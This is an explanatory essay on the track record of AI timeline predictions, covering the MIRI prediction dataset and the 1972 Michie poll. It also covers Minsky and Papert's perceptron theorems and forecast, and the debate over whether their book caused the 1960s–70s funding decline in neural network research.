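Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter searched the literature for predictions about AI on behalf of the Singularity Institute, a research group worried about advanced AI and now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). They found 257 made since 1950. *How We’re Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) analyses the collection, concentrating on the 95 predictions that gave a date. Predictions without a date can describe what would follow if human-level AI arrived, or argue that it never will.

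### From sentences to years

*AI timeline prediction data* lists the rules Armstrong used to reduce each of the 95 predictions to the one year in which its author expected human-level AI. If a prediction gave a range, he took the middle and rounded down, so "2020 to 2041" would become 2030. If it gave a year with even odds, he used that year. He counted a group of experts as one prediction and used the median member's date. He did not adjust the dates of predictions about only partial AI or only superintelligent AI, because the collection held roughly as many of one as of the other.

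He had to interpret some phrases himself. "Within thirty years", written in 2000, could mean a deadline of 2030 or a range centred on 2015. Because others might interpret such phrases differently, he also published the data without his estimates and encouraged readers to make their own. His own 2007 forecast that AI would arrive in 2207, which he no longer stood by, is in the collection as a non-expert prediction.

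AI Impacts later reanalysed the collection under different rules, which its *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* explains. Someone who expects AI "in about 100 years" and someone who expects it "within about 100 years" probably mean much the same, but Armstrong's rules could date their predictions fifty years apart. AI Impacts instead recorded the year by which each person's words implied that AI was more likely than not. This rule is also flawed, because it turns "AI will obviously exist before 3000" into a prediction for the year 3000. The median date was 2030 under Armstrong's rules and 2037 under AI Impacts' rule. This difference is small compared with the disagreement among the experts, whose dates were often fifty years apart.

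### Is AI always twenty years away?

According to a common joke, human-level AI is always twenty years away. The cynical explanation is that twenty years is soon enough to make a researcher's work seem important, but too far off for anyone to prove the forecast wrong during the researcher's career.

To test this, Armstrong and Sotala counted how many years away each prediction put AI. Of 62 expert predictions, 21 (34%) put it 16 to 25 years away, as did 13 (39%) of 33 predictions by non-experts, such as journalists and amateurs. Armstrong and Sotala considered the cluster among experts only weak evidence for the joke, and were more troubled by the similarity between the two groups. If AI researchers knew something useful about dates, one would expect their predictions to differ from journalists' and to agree more with each other. Armstrong and Sotala conceded that the experts might still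 prove more accurate. With only 33 non-expert predictions, the comparison could also easily have missed a moderate difference.

A forecaster who said every decade that AI was twenty years away would not necessarily be biased. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* points out that some reasonable beliefs about how long AI will take to arrive stay the same as time passes. If AI requires one lucky discovery that has a 3.4% chance of happening each year, the chance of still waiting after twenty years is 0.966 to the power of 20, or about one half. A forecaster in 1960 would then be right to give even odds of AI by 1980 and, if it had not arrived by then, even odds of AI by 2000.

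Nobody knows the yearly chance that AI will be developed. Each decade without AI is a reason to think the chance is lower than it seemed, so a careful forecaster's estimate of the remaining wait should grow somewhat.

The collection can't show whether people said "twenty years" in every decade, because it has a large gap between 1971 and 1992. Muehlhauser found only three individual predictions of human-level AI published in that period, two by the roboticist Hans Moravec and one by the AI scientist David Waltz. Both men had worked out when computers might match their estimates of the brain's computing power.

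The Maes–Garreau law, which says that people predict AI for the end of their own lives, just in time to save them from death, seems to be false, at least for the people whose predictions were collected. Kevin Kelly, an editor of the magazine Wired, formulated it in 2007, influenced by Pattie Maes of MIT and the writer Joel Garreau. Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the life expectancy of 55 predictors, and only 12 of them (22%) had put AI within five years of their expected death. If the law were true, a 30-year-old would predict a wait of about fifty years and a 70-year-old a wait of about fifteen, but AI Impacts found practically no correlation between age and predicted wait (-0.017).

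### Why expertise might not help

Before they looked at the data, Armstrong and Sotala had reasons to expect poor forecasts from experts. Psychologists have studied which kinds of task let experts develop good judgement, and Armstrong and Sotala put the results in a table, reworded here.

| Experts tend to judge well when | Experts tend to judge badly when |
|---|---|
| The thing they judge stays the same | It keeps changing |
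| They are judging things | They are judging behaviour |
| They agree on what they are looking at | They disagree about it |
| The problem is fairly predictable | It is less predictable |
| People expect some errors | People expect few errors |
| The task repeats | The task is unique |
| They get feedback | They get none |
| Objective analysis is possible | Only subjective analysis is possible |
| They can split the problem into parts | They can't |
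| Decision aids are common | Decision aids are rare |

A builder who prices kitchen extensions has most of these advantages. The jobs are similar and can be split into parts such as plumbing and wiring, and the builder learns within months whether a quote was right. Someone predicting human-level AI is judging a machine that has never existed, and will probably get no feedback for decades. The only feature Armstrong and Sotala found clearly in the AI forecaster's favour is that people expect and allow errors.

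Experts can improve their forecasts by splitting up the problem, building a model and checking it against data, or making short-term predictions along the way. Some of the forecasters did this, but a surprising number did not. Armstrong and Sotala cite Good's 1962 forecast and Armstrong's own from 2007 as ones based simply on the predictor's feelings.

### Can failed predictions discredit new ones?

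Fifteen of the predictions had failed by 2012 because their dates had passed without human-level AI. They had put human-level AI about as many years away as the other predictions in the collection did. Armstrong and Sotala inferred that recent predictions probably had the same biases and errors as the failed ones.

AI Impacts argued that this inference is mistaken, because a forecast can fail only once its date has passed. In a small example adapted from theirs, three people in each of the years 1980, 1990 and 2000 predict when AI will arrive. One says in ten years, one in twenty, and one in thirty. By the end of 2010 AI has not arrived, so all three predictions from 1980 have failed, along with two from 1990 and one from 2000. Of these six failed predictions, three were for ten years ahead, two for twenty, and only one for thirty, even though the nine predictions were evenly split among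 the three timeframes.

Failed predictions therefore tend to have shorter timelines than the full set, even when forecasters' habits never change. The full set would look like the failures only if newer forecasters gave shorter timelines than older ones did. In the example, the two could match if nine new people made predictions in 2010 and six said ten years, three said twenty and nobody said thirty. So the resemblance Armstrong and Sotala found suggests that recent forecasters behaved differently from earlier ones, the opposite of what they inferred.

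AI Impacts compared predictions from before and after 2000 and found that the two groups were similar, which they counted as some evidence against current forecasting methods. It isn't strong evidence, since people made most of the predictions within about twenty years of each other.

Much of the collection also cannot be scored yet. The median predicted date under Armstrong's rules is 2030, so about half of the predictions are still open in late 2026. If human-level AI arrived around 2030, the median forecast in this supposedly poor record would be almost exactly right, though many individual forecasts would still be off by decades.

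The very early predictions do stand out as more optimistic. AI Impacts removed duplicates, survey results and other unsuitable entries from the collection of 95 predictions and added a few missing ones, leaving 65. The median prediction put AI 30 years away, and all six predictions from before 1980 gave a shorter time. If early forecasters had been like later ones, each prediction would have had an even chance of falling below the median, and the chance of all six doing so would have been 1.6% (one half to the power of six).

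That calculation treats the six forecasts as independent, but the early researchers were a small group and influenced one another. When Minsky predicted in 1961 that machines might surpass people within a lifetime, he added that he believed Simon and his colleagues shared his view. The 1.6% figure therefore overstates the evidence that early public forecasts were unusually optimistic, though that evidence agrees with the individual record.

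### Whose predictions get collected

Muehlhauser found that about 70% of the 65 predictions came from three groups. Five came from the earliest AI scientists. Eighteen came from a close-knit circle of futurists who met in the 1990s, largely on mailing lists about topics such as transhumanism. Twenty-three came from interviews that the transhumanist Alexander Kruel conducted in 2011 and 2012 with a more varied group, including the mathematician Timothy Gowers and Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind.

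Muehlhauser's page lists 29 predictions as "other", which is probably a mistake for 19. With 29, the four counts add up to 75 instead of 65. The three named groups total 46, and he gives their share as about 70%, which fits a total of 65 (71%) better than 75 (61%).

The collection may consist mainly of predictions by people close to those who built it. MIRI, which commissioned the search, had also created LessWrong, the website that published most of Kruel's interviews, and one of the 1990s futurists had co-founded MIRI. Muehlhauser suspects that searchers with friends in machine learning might have found quite different forecasts. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) cites a count by AI Impacts of around 1,300 public predictions, of varying quality, by 2018. The 65 predictions in the collection are about 5% of that number.

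People also remember bold claims better than dull ones. *Overly Optimistic AI Predictions*, the web list that misdates Simon's best-known line, includes only forecasts that proved far too optimistic. Its compiler presents them as a way to "calibrate our expectations for current AI forecasts", but even if every entry were accurate, a list of failures couldn't show how often forecasts turn out to be right.

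Selection begins even earlier, because people who doubt that AI will arrive soon have less reason to make a public prediction. To look for this effect, AI Impacts compared the median dates from seven surveys with public statements by similar people. Three medians were 7 to 23 years later than the statements, three fell within the range of the statements, and one was two years earlier. AI Impacts put the typical difference at roughly a decade.

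That estimate is rough. Two of the seven comparisons used Kruel's interviews, which count as both surveys and statements. But the true difference could be larger, because surveys usually ask directly for the year by which AI is as likely as not to exist, while someone who says publicly that AI will exist by 2060 may think it more likely than not by 2040.

Predictions also seem to vary with the forecaster's field. In public statements since 2000, the median predicted date was 2033 among researchers working on artificial general intelligence and 2051 among other AI researchers. People who expect artificial general intelligence soon are presumably more likely to choose to work on it.

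### The poll of 1972

The best evidence of what less outspoken researchers thought in the early years is a 1972 poll, which Michie reported in *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence* (*Nature*, 1973). In it, 67 British and American computer scientists working in or close to machine intelligence estimated how many years it would take to build a computing system with adult human-level intelligence. Sotala's *Self-assessment in expert AI predictions* gives the number who chose each answer, and these numbers add up to 63.

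| Years until adult human-level AI | People | Share | Date implied |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 0% | 1977 |
| 10 | 1 | 2% | 1982 |
| 20 | 16 | 25% | 1992 |
| 50 | 20 | 32% | 2022 |
| More than 50 | 26 | 41% | After 2022 |

Muehlhauser summarises the same poll as 27% for 20 years or less, 32% for 20 to 50 years, and 42% for more than 50 years. The last figure should be 41%, since 26 of 63 is 41.3%.

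The median of the 63 answers is "50 years", which implies 2022. As of late 2026, that forecast is at least four years too early, compared with at least 46 years for Simon's 1960 forecast. The fifty-year answers were still open when Grace wrote about the poll in 2015. That date has now passed, so only the answers of the 41% who said more than fifty years are still open.

The poll suggests that the field as a whole was not wildly optimistic. Nearly three quarters of the respondents chose fifty years or more, while all six of the early public predictions in the cleaned collection were for less than thirty. AI Impacts compared the poll with ten surveys taken since 2005 and found that its median predicted wait was the third longest of the eleven, so the scientists polled in 1972 were apparently no more optimistic than their successors.

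This is easy to miss in a collection of public predictions. The original MIRI collection counted a whole survey as one prediction, and according to Grace it apparently listed this poll twice, once under Michie's name and once under two other researchers' names. It had only eleven other predictions from before 1980, and the poll's respondents outnumber those by almost six to one.

Sotala thought the poll somewhat supported the idea that most experts are more pessimistic than those who volunteer predictions, but stressed that it was a single data point. Someone who expected AI in 35 years had to choose between 20 and 50, so the true median may be well below 50. AI Impacts' *Michie Survey* notes that the article gives few details of the method, and that it isn't clear whether Michie ran the poll himself. Nobody seems to have asked the respondents how confident they were. Michie wrote that there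 was no objective basis for predicting the field's progress, and that he could only record samples of opinion.

By 1972, researchers had watched sixteen years of slow progress since the Dartmouth workshop. *Forecasting and assessing the impact of artificial intelligence on society* (Firschein, Fischler and colleagues, 1973) described machines as "still remote" from human-level thought. The respondents may always have been more cautious than Simon and Minsky, or they may have shared their optimism in 1960 and lost it. In either case, researchers did not keep predicting that human-level AI was twenty years away.

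### Long-range forecasts outside AI

Since the record of AI predictions is so thin, it would help to know how well people predict anything ten or more years ahead. Muehlhauser studied old forecasting exercises in 2019 to find out, but mostly found that it is hard to draw lessons from them.

Many of the forecasts were too vague to score. In 1964 forecasters expected the year 2000 to have "sophisticated, high-IQ machines", but it is unclear whether a program that did well only on IQ tests would count. Other forecasts were precise but hard to check. One from 1967 predicted how many Americans would be aged 14 and over in 2000. Researchers later found two sources for the actual number, but they disagreed substantially, and one counted only people aged 15 and over.

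Even a reliable count of hits and misses would not have been enough to judge the forecasts. Forecasters rarely gave probabilities, so their confidence could seldom be compared with the results. The exercises also usually lacked a simple rival method, such as extending the existing trend, to show whether the questions were easy. Even the most prominent exercises seem to have ended without their organisers or funders checking the results, so participants had little incentive to be accurate. When one method did better than another, the studies could seldom show why.

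Muehlhauser then commissioned a new study, meant to cover at least 400 long-range forecasts, but it also had problems. The researchers treated every forecast as a prediction of when something would first happen. For example, a 1975 forecast correctly described the antennas that certain deep-space communication stations would have in 1985, but the researchers marked it as wrong by 13 years because the stations already had those antennas in 1972. Muehlhauser advised against drawing major conclusions from the study.

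He found the work of the psychologist Philip Tetlock more useful. Tetlock had asked political and economic experts questions with a fixed set of possible answers, such as whether a country's defence spending would rise, fall or stay about the same, so he knew how well random guessing would do. The experts' stated probabilities missed the actual frequencies by an average of about 15 percentage points on questions one or two years ahead and about 16 on longer-term questions. Non-experts missed by about 15 and 14, so they were slightly better calibrated than the experts on the longer-term questions.

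Tetlock has written that expert accuracy "declined toward chance five years out". Muehlhauser agreed that accuracy declined, but found the decline smaller than he had assumed. Tetlock's 2005 results also covered fairly short periods. "Long-term" usually meant three to five years, and only a few of his ten-year forecasts and none of his 25-year ones had come due by then.

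## What did Minsky and Papert prove about perceptrons, and what did they predict?

Some AI forecasts are about whether a method will ever be fruitful, not when. The best-known example is Minsky and Papert's judgement about neural networks in *Perceptrons* (1969). They proved that the simplest trainable networks can't do certain tasks unless the networks meet impractical conditions, and those proofs still hold. They also judged that adding more trainable layers would be "sterile", which turned out to be wrong.

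### How a perceptron learns

A perceptron answers a yes-or-no question about a picture. *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (Olazaran, 1991) describes the Mark 1, the first perceptron that Rosenblatt's team built. It had 400 light sensors and 512 "association units", each wired to up to 40 of the sensors. The wiring was largely random and stayed fixed. Each unit switched on or off depending on what its sensors detected.

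The machine multiplied each unit's signal (1 for on, 0 for off) by a number called a weight, added up the results, and answered yes if the sum exceeded a threshold. Suppose there are three signals with weights of 2, -1 and 0.5, and the threshold is 1. If the first and third signals are on, the sum is 2.5 and the answer is yes. If the first and second are on, the sum is 1, which does not exceed the threshold, so the answer is no.

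To train the machine, a trainer shows it a picture and compares its answer with the correct one. If the machine wrongly answers no, every weight whose signal was on goes up by a fixed amount. If it wrongly answers yes, those weights go down by the same amount. Weights whose signals were off stay the same because they didn't contribute to the mistake. If the second answer above should have been yes, a correction of 0.5 would change the first two weights to 2.5 and -0.5. The sum would then be 2, and the machine would answer correctly.

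Rosenblatt's convergence theorem shows that the training process eventually ends, even though adjusting the weights to correct the answer for one picture can make the answer for another wrong. The theorem holds provided that some set of weights classifies all the training pictures correctly and each picture keeps coming up. Minsky at first didn't believe the result, and later said he had "tremendous admiration" for Rosenblatt for guessing it.

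*Reading Perceptron Book*, Yuxi Liu's essay working through the book's theorems, gives the maximum number of corrections as (R/γ)², where R is the size of the largest input and γ is the gap that the best weights leave between the "yes" pictures and the "no" pictures. If the gap is ten times narrower, training may need a hundred times as many corrections. The theorem applies only if some set of weights separates the two groups of pictures.

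### What Rosenblatt showed and what he promised

In July 1958 the US Office of Naval Research, which was funding the project, presented the perceptron to the press in Washington. The Mark 1 did not exist yet, so Rosenblatt simulated a perceptron on an IBM 704 computer. Squares were placed at random on the left or right of a field, and the program identified the correct side in 97 of 100 trials. Rosenblatt said it had learned the difference after 30 to 40 squares.

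This was an easy task for a perceptron, which treats pictures as similar if they cover many of the same sensors. Two squares on the left often overlap, while a square on the left and one on the right don't. Olazaran points out that the program could not have told squares from triangles of about the same size if both had appeared at random positions.

The claims that surrounded the demonstration were much larger, and they came from several people.

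| Claim | Who made it |
|---|---|
| The machine will walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious | The Navy, according to the New York Times |
| Later perceptrons will recognise people and call out their names | Rosenblatt, according to the New York Times |
| Instant translation of speech is one difficult step away | Rosenblatt, according to the New York Times |
| The perceptron is "the first serious rival to the human brain ever devised" | The New Yorker |
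| The perceptron is "capable of having original ideas" | Rosenblatt, in a 1959 publication |

Rosenblatt later complained that the popular press had handled the announcement like "a pack of happy bloodhounds". But the reporters were not solely to blame, since Rosenblatt himself wrote the last claim in the table. The Navy also wanted publicity. Marshall Yovits, who was responsible for the funding, told Olazaran that a government organisation needs press releases to keep public support.

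Rosenblatt was more careful when he wrote for specialists. His 1962 book *Principles of Neurodynamics* listed fifteen unsolved problems, including how to train connections before the final layer. He called two others, separating a figure from its background and recognising abstract relations, "the most baffling impediments" to further progress. Olazaran argues that the usual story of Rosenblatt's exaggerated claims leaves out these admissions. They show that he understood his machine's limits, but newspaper readers wouldn't have learned about these admissions.

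The press reports gave no dates for these achievements, but anyone who took "one more step" to mean a few years would have been wrong by decades. Computers can now recognise faces and translate speech, using networks with many trained layers.

Minsky and Papert wrote that the "solemn experts" who complained about exaggeration in the field's early days had been more wrong than the enthusiasts. But by 1969, they thought it was time for stricter standards.

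### Two inputs and one contradiction

The simplest task that a single layer of weights can't do is "exclusive or", or XOR. The answer should be yes if exactly one of two inputs is on, and no if neither or both are. Suppose one unit receives the two inputs directly, with weights *a* and *b* and threshold *t*. It would have to meet four conditions:

- With neither input on, the sum is 0 and the answer must be no, so *t* can't be negative.
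- With only the first input on, the answer must be yes, so *a* is greater than *t*.
- With only the second input on, the answer must be yes, so *b* is greater than *t*.
- With both inputs on, the answer must be no, so *a* + *b* can't be greater than *t*.

The second and third conditions make *a* + *b* greater than 2*t*. Since *t* isn't negative, 2*t* is at least as large as *t*, so *a* + *b* is greater than *t*. This contradicts the fourth condition, so no weights will work, however long the training lasts.

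An extra unit between the inputs and the output solves the problem. Olazaran gives a network in which this "hidden" unit receives both inputs with weights of 1 and has a threshold of 1.5, so it switches on only when both inputs are on. The output unit receives both inputs with weights of 1 and the hidden unit's signal with a weight of -2, and has a threshold of 0.5.

| First input | Second input | Hidden unit | Output unit's sum | Answer |
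|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Off | 0 | No |
| 1 | 0 | Off | 1 | Yes |
| 0 | 1 | Off | 1 | Yes |
| 1 | 1 | On | 1 + 1 - 2 = 0 | No |

Researchers knew all this well before 1969. In a 1961 review, J. K. Hawkins used XOR to illustrate the limits of single-layer networks. He noted that networks with several layers could compute any logical function, but that nobody had found a general way to teach the intermediate layers.

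Rosenblatt's design can compute XOR if one of the perceptron's association units is connected to both inputs. The hidden unit in this network has fixed weights, so it could be that association unit. Minsky and Papert therefore studied the harder question of how much of a picture a single association unit must take as input.

### How much must one unit see?

Minsky and Papert defined the order of a perceptron as the largest number of points that any one of its association units takes as input. The order of a task is the lowest order of any perceptron that can do it. Without some limit of this kind on the units, there would be nothing to prove, because one unit could take in the whole picture and compute the answer by itself.

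Some tasks that seem to involve a whole figure have a low order. A figure is convex if a straight line between any two of its points never leaves it. To check this, a perceptron can use one unit for each set of three points in a line. The unit fires if the two outer points are in the figure and the middle one isn't. If any unit fires, the figure isn't convex. Each unit depends on only three points, however large the picture is.

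Parity, which asks whether the number of black squares in a picture is odd, is much harder for a perceptron. With two squares it is the same as XOR. Minsky and Papert proved that its order equals the number of squares, so at least one unit has to see the whole picture. Liu sets out the proof, which has three main steps:

1. Any perceptron can be rewritten, without raising its order, so that each association unit switches on when every square in a particular group is black. Moving the black squares around doesn't change parity, so all groups of the same size can have the same weight.
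2. The weighted sum then depends only on how many squares are black. If no group has more than *k* squares, the sum is a polynomial of degree *k* at most. For example, *n* black squares contain *n*(*n* - 1)/2 pairs, which is a polynomial of degree 2.
3. As the number of black squares rises from zero to the total, the correct answer switches between no and yes at every step, so the sum has to cross the threshold each time. A polynomial of degree *k* can cross a fixed level at most *k* times (a straight line crosses once, a parabola twice). So *k* must be at least the total number of squares.

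Computing parity on the Mark 1 would have needed a unit wired to all 400 sensors, but none of its units could be wired to more than 40.

Another hard task is deciding whether a picture is connected, meaning that all its black parts join into one figure. In an earlier paper, *Linearly Unrecognizable Patterns*, Minsky and Papert asked how far evidence from small portions of an object can settle questions about the whole. They suspected that such evidence would not settle connectedness without a very complicated procedure.

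Minsky and Papert prove this first for perceptrons whose units each see only a small patch. One version of the argument uses four long parallel lines whose ends join in pairs. At each end, the joins can be adjacent, linking the top two lines and the bottom two, or nested, linking the outer two and the inner two. The lines form two separate loops if both ends have the same kind of join, and a single loop otherwise.

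Suppose both ends start with adjacent joins. There are two loops, so the sum must not exceed the threshold. Switching either end alone to nested joins makes a single loop, so either change must raise the sum above the threshold. No unit takes input from both ends, so when both ends switch, the two increases add up and the sum is even further above the threshold. But the figure now has two loops again, and the perceptron wrongly classifies it as connected. This is the same contradiction as in XOR, with the two ends of the figure in place of the two inputs.

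Limiting the number of points each unit sees, instead of the size of its patch, doesn't help, because the number needed grows with the size of the picture. This was harder to prove, and Minsky and Papert later recalled that the proof had taken them many months. For a grid of 100 by 100 squares whose opposite edges join up, some units would each have to look at many hundreds of squares.

Perceptrons can still measure something close to connectedness, the Euler number, which is the number of separate figures in a picture minus the number of holes. It equals the number of black squares, minus the number of adjacent black pairs, plus the number of two-by-two black blocks, so a perceptron can compute it with units that each see at most four squares. If the figures have no holes, a perceptron could use the Euler number to determine whether the picture is connected.

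Even if a perceptron's units each cover enough squares, its weights can become enormous. To compute the parity of three squares, a perceptron can use units that detect all-black groups, with a weight of 1 for each single square, -2 for each pair and 4 for the group of three. The sum is then 1 if the number of black squares is odd and 0 if it is even. Each additional square doubles the largest weight. With these units, the weight on the largest group cannot be smaller if the sum has to differ by at least 1 between odd and even. The largest weight is therefore 524,288 for 20 squares, and for the Mark 1's 400 sensors it has 121 digits.

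Large weights also make training slow. Rosenblatt's rule changes a weight by one fixed step at a time, so starting from zero it would need at least 524,288 corrections to learn the parity of 20 squares. Minsky and Papert used such cases to question the value of the convergence theorem. A real machine has finitely many settings, so it could also find the right one eventually by trying them all. They thought the useful question was how much faster the learning rule was than trying every setting.

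They also pointed out that an ordinary computer program can check connectedness easily. The program starts at one black square, erases that square and every black square it can reach through neighbours, and sees whether any black squares are left. David Block, a colleague of Rosenblatt's, replied in 1970 that people are bad at these tasks too. The cover of *Perceptrons* shows two patterns, one connected and one not, and Block wrote that it was virtually impossible to tell by eye which was which.

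Olazaran, a sociologist of science, takes this exchange as evidence that the book's results didn't force researchers to give up on neural networks. This seems right, because although the theorems were proven, people could reasonably disagree about whether a machine meant to imitate human perception needed to compute parity.

### The judgement about more layers

Almost all of the book concerns perceptrons with a single trainable layer, and the forecast about networks with more layers is a short passage in the last chapter. Minsky and Papert listed the perceptron's attractions, including its mathematical simplicity and its learning theorem, and saw no reason to think any of them would "carry over to the many-layered version". Their "intuitive judgement" was that the extension to more layers was sterile, and they thought it important for researchers to explain or overturn that judgement.

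Liu calls this an infamous prediction, which makes it sound more confident than it was. Minsky and Papert described it as intuition, gave no date or probability, and added that someone might yet discover a powerful convergence theorem for networks with many layers. Olazaran compares that remark to an insurance policy against later developments. The remark also gave other researchers a fairly clear idea of what would prove the judgement wrong.

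Minsky and Papert were firmer about networks with many layers. If every unit has a limited number of connections, a network with a fixed number of layers can compute only tasks of limited order. But that limit rises quickly as layers are added. If each unit takes input from ten units in the layer below, a unit in the second layer can depend on 100 squares, and one in the fourth layer can depend on all 10,000 squares of a 100-by-100 picture. They wrote that without any limit on connections, a layered network could compute so much that there was little of interest to prove about it.

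Earlier experiments gave Minsky and Papert some reason for pessimism. By their account, perhaps a hundred groups had tried perceptron-like machines, generally with disappointing results. The machines worked well on very simple problems but did much worse as the tasks got harder, and making them larger or running them longer usually didn't help much.

Neural network researchers were stuck as well. At Stanford University, Bernard Widrow's group could train a first layer if the second had fixed weights and took a majority vote. When too many first-layer units voted the wrong way, the group's procedure corrected the mistaken unit whose sum was closest to giving the right answer. In 1962 Widrow also reported success with a small network in which both layers could change, but his group never found a general rule for training both. "I couldn't imagine anything to do it", he told Olazaran. Charles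 Rosen, who led a similar project at the Stanford Research Institute, called training more than one layer the "most critical" problem his group had failed to solve.

The threshold explains much of the difficulty. When a network gives a wrong answer, the trainer knows what the output should have been but not what each hidden unit should have done. Trying small changes to the hidden units' weights seldom shows the trainer which direction is right, because a unit that is either fully on or fully off usually gives the same output as before.

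Minsky and Papert's critics agreed with them about the state of the evidence but drew a different conclusion from it. Block wrote that perceptron researchers had regarded the single-layer machine as "a temporary handhold", and that Minsky and Papert treated it as "the final structure". Widrow thought their theorems were good mathematics but largely irrelevant, because his group was already working with more complicated networks.

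### From backpropagation to today's networks

The method Widrow had been looking for, backpropagation, became widely known in 1986, when David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams published an account of it. Each unit's output in their networks rises smoothly as its sum increases, rather than jumping at a threshold, so a small change to any weight slightly changes the network's answer.

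During training, a program measures the error in the network's answer and calculates how a slight change in each weight leading to the output would affect that error. It then works backwards through the network, using those weights to calculate how much each hidden unit contributed to the error. Finally, it changes every weight a little in the direction that reduces the error and moves on to the next example.

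Olazaran describes backpropagation as a generalisation of a learning rule that Widrow and his student Marcian Hoff developed in 1960, independently of Rosenblatt's. Rosenblatt's rule always makes corrections of the same size, while theirs makes larger corrections for larger errors. The Widrow-Hoff rule worked only for a single layer, and the extension to hidden layers did not become well known until 1986.

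Minsky and Papert did not withdraw their criticism when they reissued *Perceptrons* in 1988. They added a prologue and epilogue but kept the main text of the lightly corrected 1972 printing. Liu writes that they felt people had failed to learn the book's lesson and that history was repeating itself. According to a publisher's summary on Barnes & Noble's website (2017), they used the added chapter to identify a central theoretical challenge, which was to understand how "objects" or "agents" with individuality can emerge in a network.

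Papert described the dispute more playfully, as a fairy tale, in an essay from the same year. Daily Papert's *One AI or Many?* reprints the passage, in which Minsky and Papert are the huntsman sent to kill Snow White, who stands for neural networks and turns out not to be dead. Papert also admitted elsewhere to "some hostility" behind the research, partly because he and Minsky thought that work on neural networks was wasting money and effort. Whether the book reduced funding for neural networks is a separate question from whether its forecast was right.

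Papert wrote in 1988 that years of trying to prove his intuitions about perceptrons had taught him how hard it is to be sure "what a computational system can or cannot do". He and Minsky had never proved their intuition that extending perceptrons to more layers would be sterile. Networks with many trained layers have led the field since 2012, so that intuition was wrong.

The strongest argument for Minsky and Papert is that they asked how the difficulty of a task grows with its size, when many others were content with small demonstrations. They warned against experiments that ignore limits which appear "as soon as the small model is scaled up". This was a fair criticism of the 1958 machine that told left from right. They also proved that some of these limits were real for perceptrons with a fixed first layer. Bottou (2017) suggests, in a foreword to a reissue of the book, that they understood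 something probably still missing from deep learning research.

Minsky and Papert were also partly right about learning theorems. Rosenblatt's guarantee did not carry over to backpropagation, which can settle on weights that no small change improves even though much better ones exist. Nobody in 1969 or 1986 had a theorem showing that training would succeed on large, useful tasks. Researchers learned by experiment that it often does. Minsky and Papert were wrong to expect little from networks without such a guarantee.

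Networks with many trained layers turned out to scale differently. In Minsky and Papert's perceptrons, the association units were fixed in advance, often at random, so a hard task might require an impractically large number of them. Backpropagation instead adjusts the hidden units to suit the task. Minsky and Papert had also argued that learning at a useful speed requires starting with a good deal of structure suited to the problem. Today's networks have some built-in structure, but much less of it is specific to the task than this argument suggests, and making them larger and training them on more data has been a major source of progress.

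Minsky and Papert's forecast would have held up well if they had set a time limit, as Shannon did in 1963, and called multilayer networks sterile only for the next fifteen years.

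## Did the critique of perceptrons cause the funding downturn?

Many people remember *Perceptrons* mainly for its supposed effect on research funding. In the usual account, as an Open University course gives it, the book often gets the credit for ending the generous funding of perceptrons, the US government cut its spending on almost every kind of AI, and the field entered its "first AI winter". A textbook that Muehlhauser quotes also blames the book, after which funding for neural networks "soon dwindled to almost nothing". Minsky encouraged this view, telling an interviewer in 1981 that there had been several thousand papers on perceptrons by 1969, "but our book put a stop to those".

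The order of events makes it hard to believe that sponsors stopped funding perceptrons because critics had shown the method was weak.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1958 | The US Office of Naval Research announces its support for Rosenblatt |
| 1961 | Minsky publishes objections to perceptrons |
| About 1963 | Minsky and Papert begin work on their book |
| Mid-1960s | Widrow's group at Stanford University leaves neural networks |
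| January 1966 | The Stanford Research Institute's neural network contract ends |
| 1966 | A US government committee reports on machine translation |
| 1969 | *Perceptrons* appears |
| 1970–73 | Congress restricts military spending on basic research |
| 1971 | Rosenblatt dies in a boating accident |
| 1973 | Britain's Science Research Council publishes the Lighthill report |

### Two groups that left early

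Olazaran interviewed many of the people involved and reconstructed the three main American projects. The project at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI) began after Rosenblatt visited in about 1959, looking for engineers who could build a cheap adjustable weight. His own machine filled a room and used a motor to turn a dial for each weight. Rosen and a colleague took up the problem with a little money from the Office of Naval Research, and from 1960 they had a much larger contract with the US Army.

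Their machine, Minos, had 6,600 adjustable weights but didn't work very well. In one test it had to sort 75 slides of military map symbols into 15 categories. A projector fault ended the test after 75 rounds of training, when Minos was still getting about five slides wrong per round, even though it had trained on those same slides.

The Army contract ended in January 1966, three years before *Perceptrons* appeared. Rosen recalled that "research money was running out" and that each small advance was getting harder. His colleague Nils Nilsson still thought networks might be useful some day, but he believed the group had gone about as far as it could with them. The group hired one of Minsky's students to teach them LISP, the main programming language of symbolic AI, and started planning the robot Shakey.

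Widrow, at Stanford University, gave a technical reason for leaving neural network research: he couldn't train networks with more than one adjustable layer. Meanwhile, his learning rule was doing very well in other fields. It could tune an antenna to ignore interference, and engineers at Bell Laboratories used it in telephone modems, where it helped send four times as much data down the same line. Although Widrow described the device in these modems as "a neural net with one neuron", people no longer counted the technique as neural network research.

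Widrow linked the change to his colleague Marcian Hoff's departure for Intel, which he dated to about 1965 or 1966. That date must be wrong, because Intel was founded in 1968. But Widrow and his colleagues published their work on adaptive antennas in 1967, so they had at least begun the change before the book came out.

### Rosenblatt's shrinking grants

Rosenblatt kept working on perceptrons until his death. His last, called Tobermory, was meant to identify a mouse from its appearance and squeak, then say aloud what it was.

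Rosenblatt had trouble funding his projects well before *Perceptrons* was published in 1969. Marvin Denicoff, who worked at the Office of Naval Research throughout the period, told Olazaran that the office could offer about $40,000 or $50,000, while the Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) could offer hundreds of thousands or even millions. He thought Rosenblatt failed to get money from ARPA because he wasn't promising a large practical pay-off. Denicoff said he knew "for a fact" that this happened well before the book.

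Richard O'Brien, who headed Rosenblatt's division at Cornell University, instead blamed the loss of Rosenblatt's funding on the Mansfield Amendment, which required military research to have a direct military use. At a tribute in July 1971, he said that Rosenblatt had received hundreds of thousands of dollars a year only a few years earlier, until the money "melted like summer snow".

The two accounts are hard to reconcile, but neither man blamed Minsky and Papert. O'Brien may have been adding up grants from several agencies, some of which may have been for other work. Rosenblatt also ran memory experiments on rats and was interested in detecting planets around other stars. A speaker at a memorial also has reason to be generous about a colleague's success.

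### Arguments that circulated before the book

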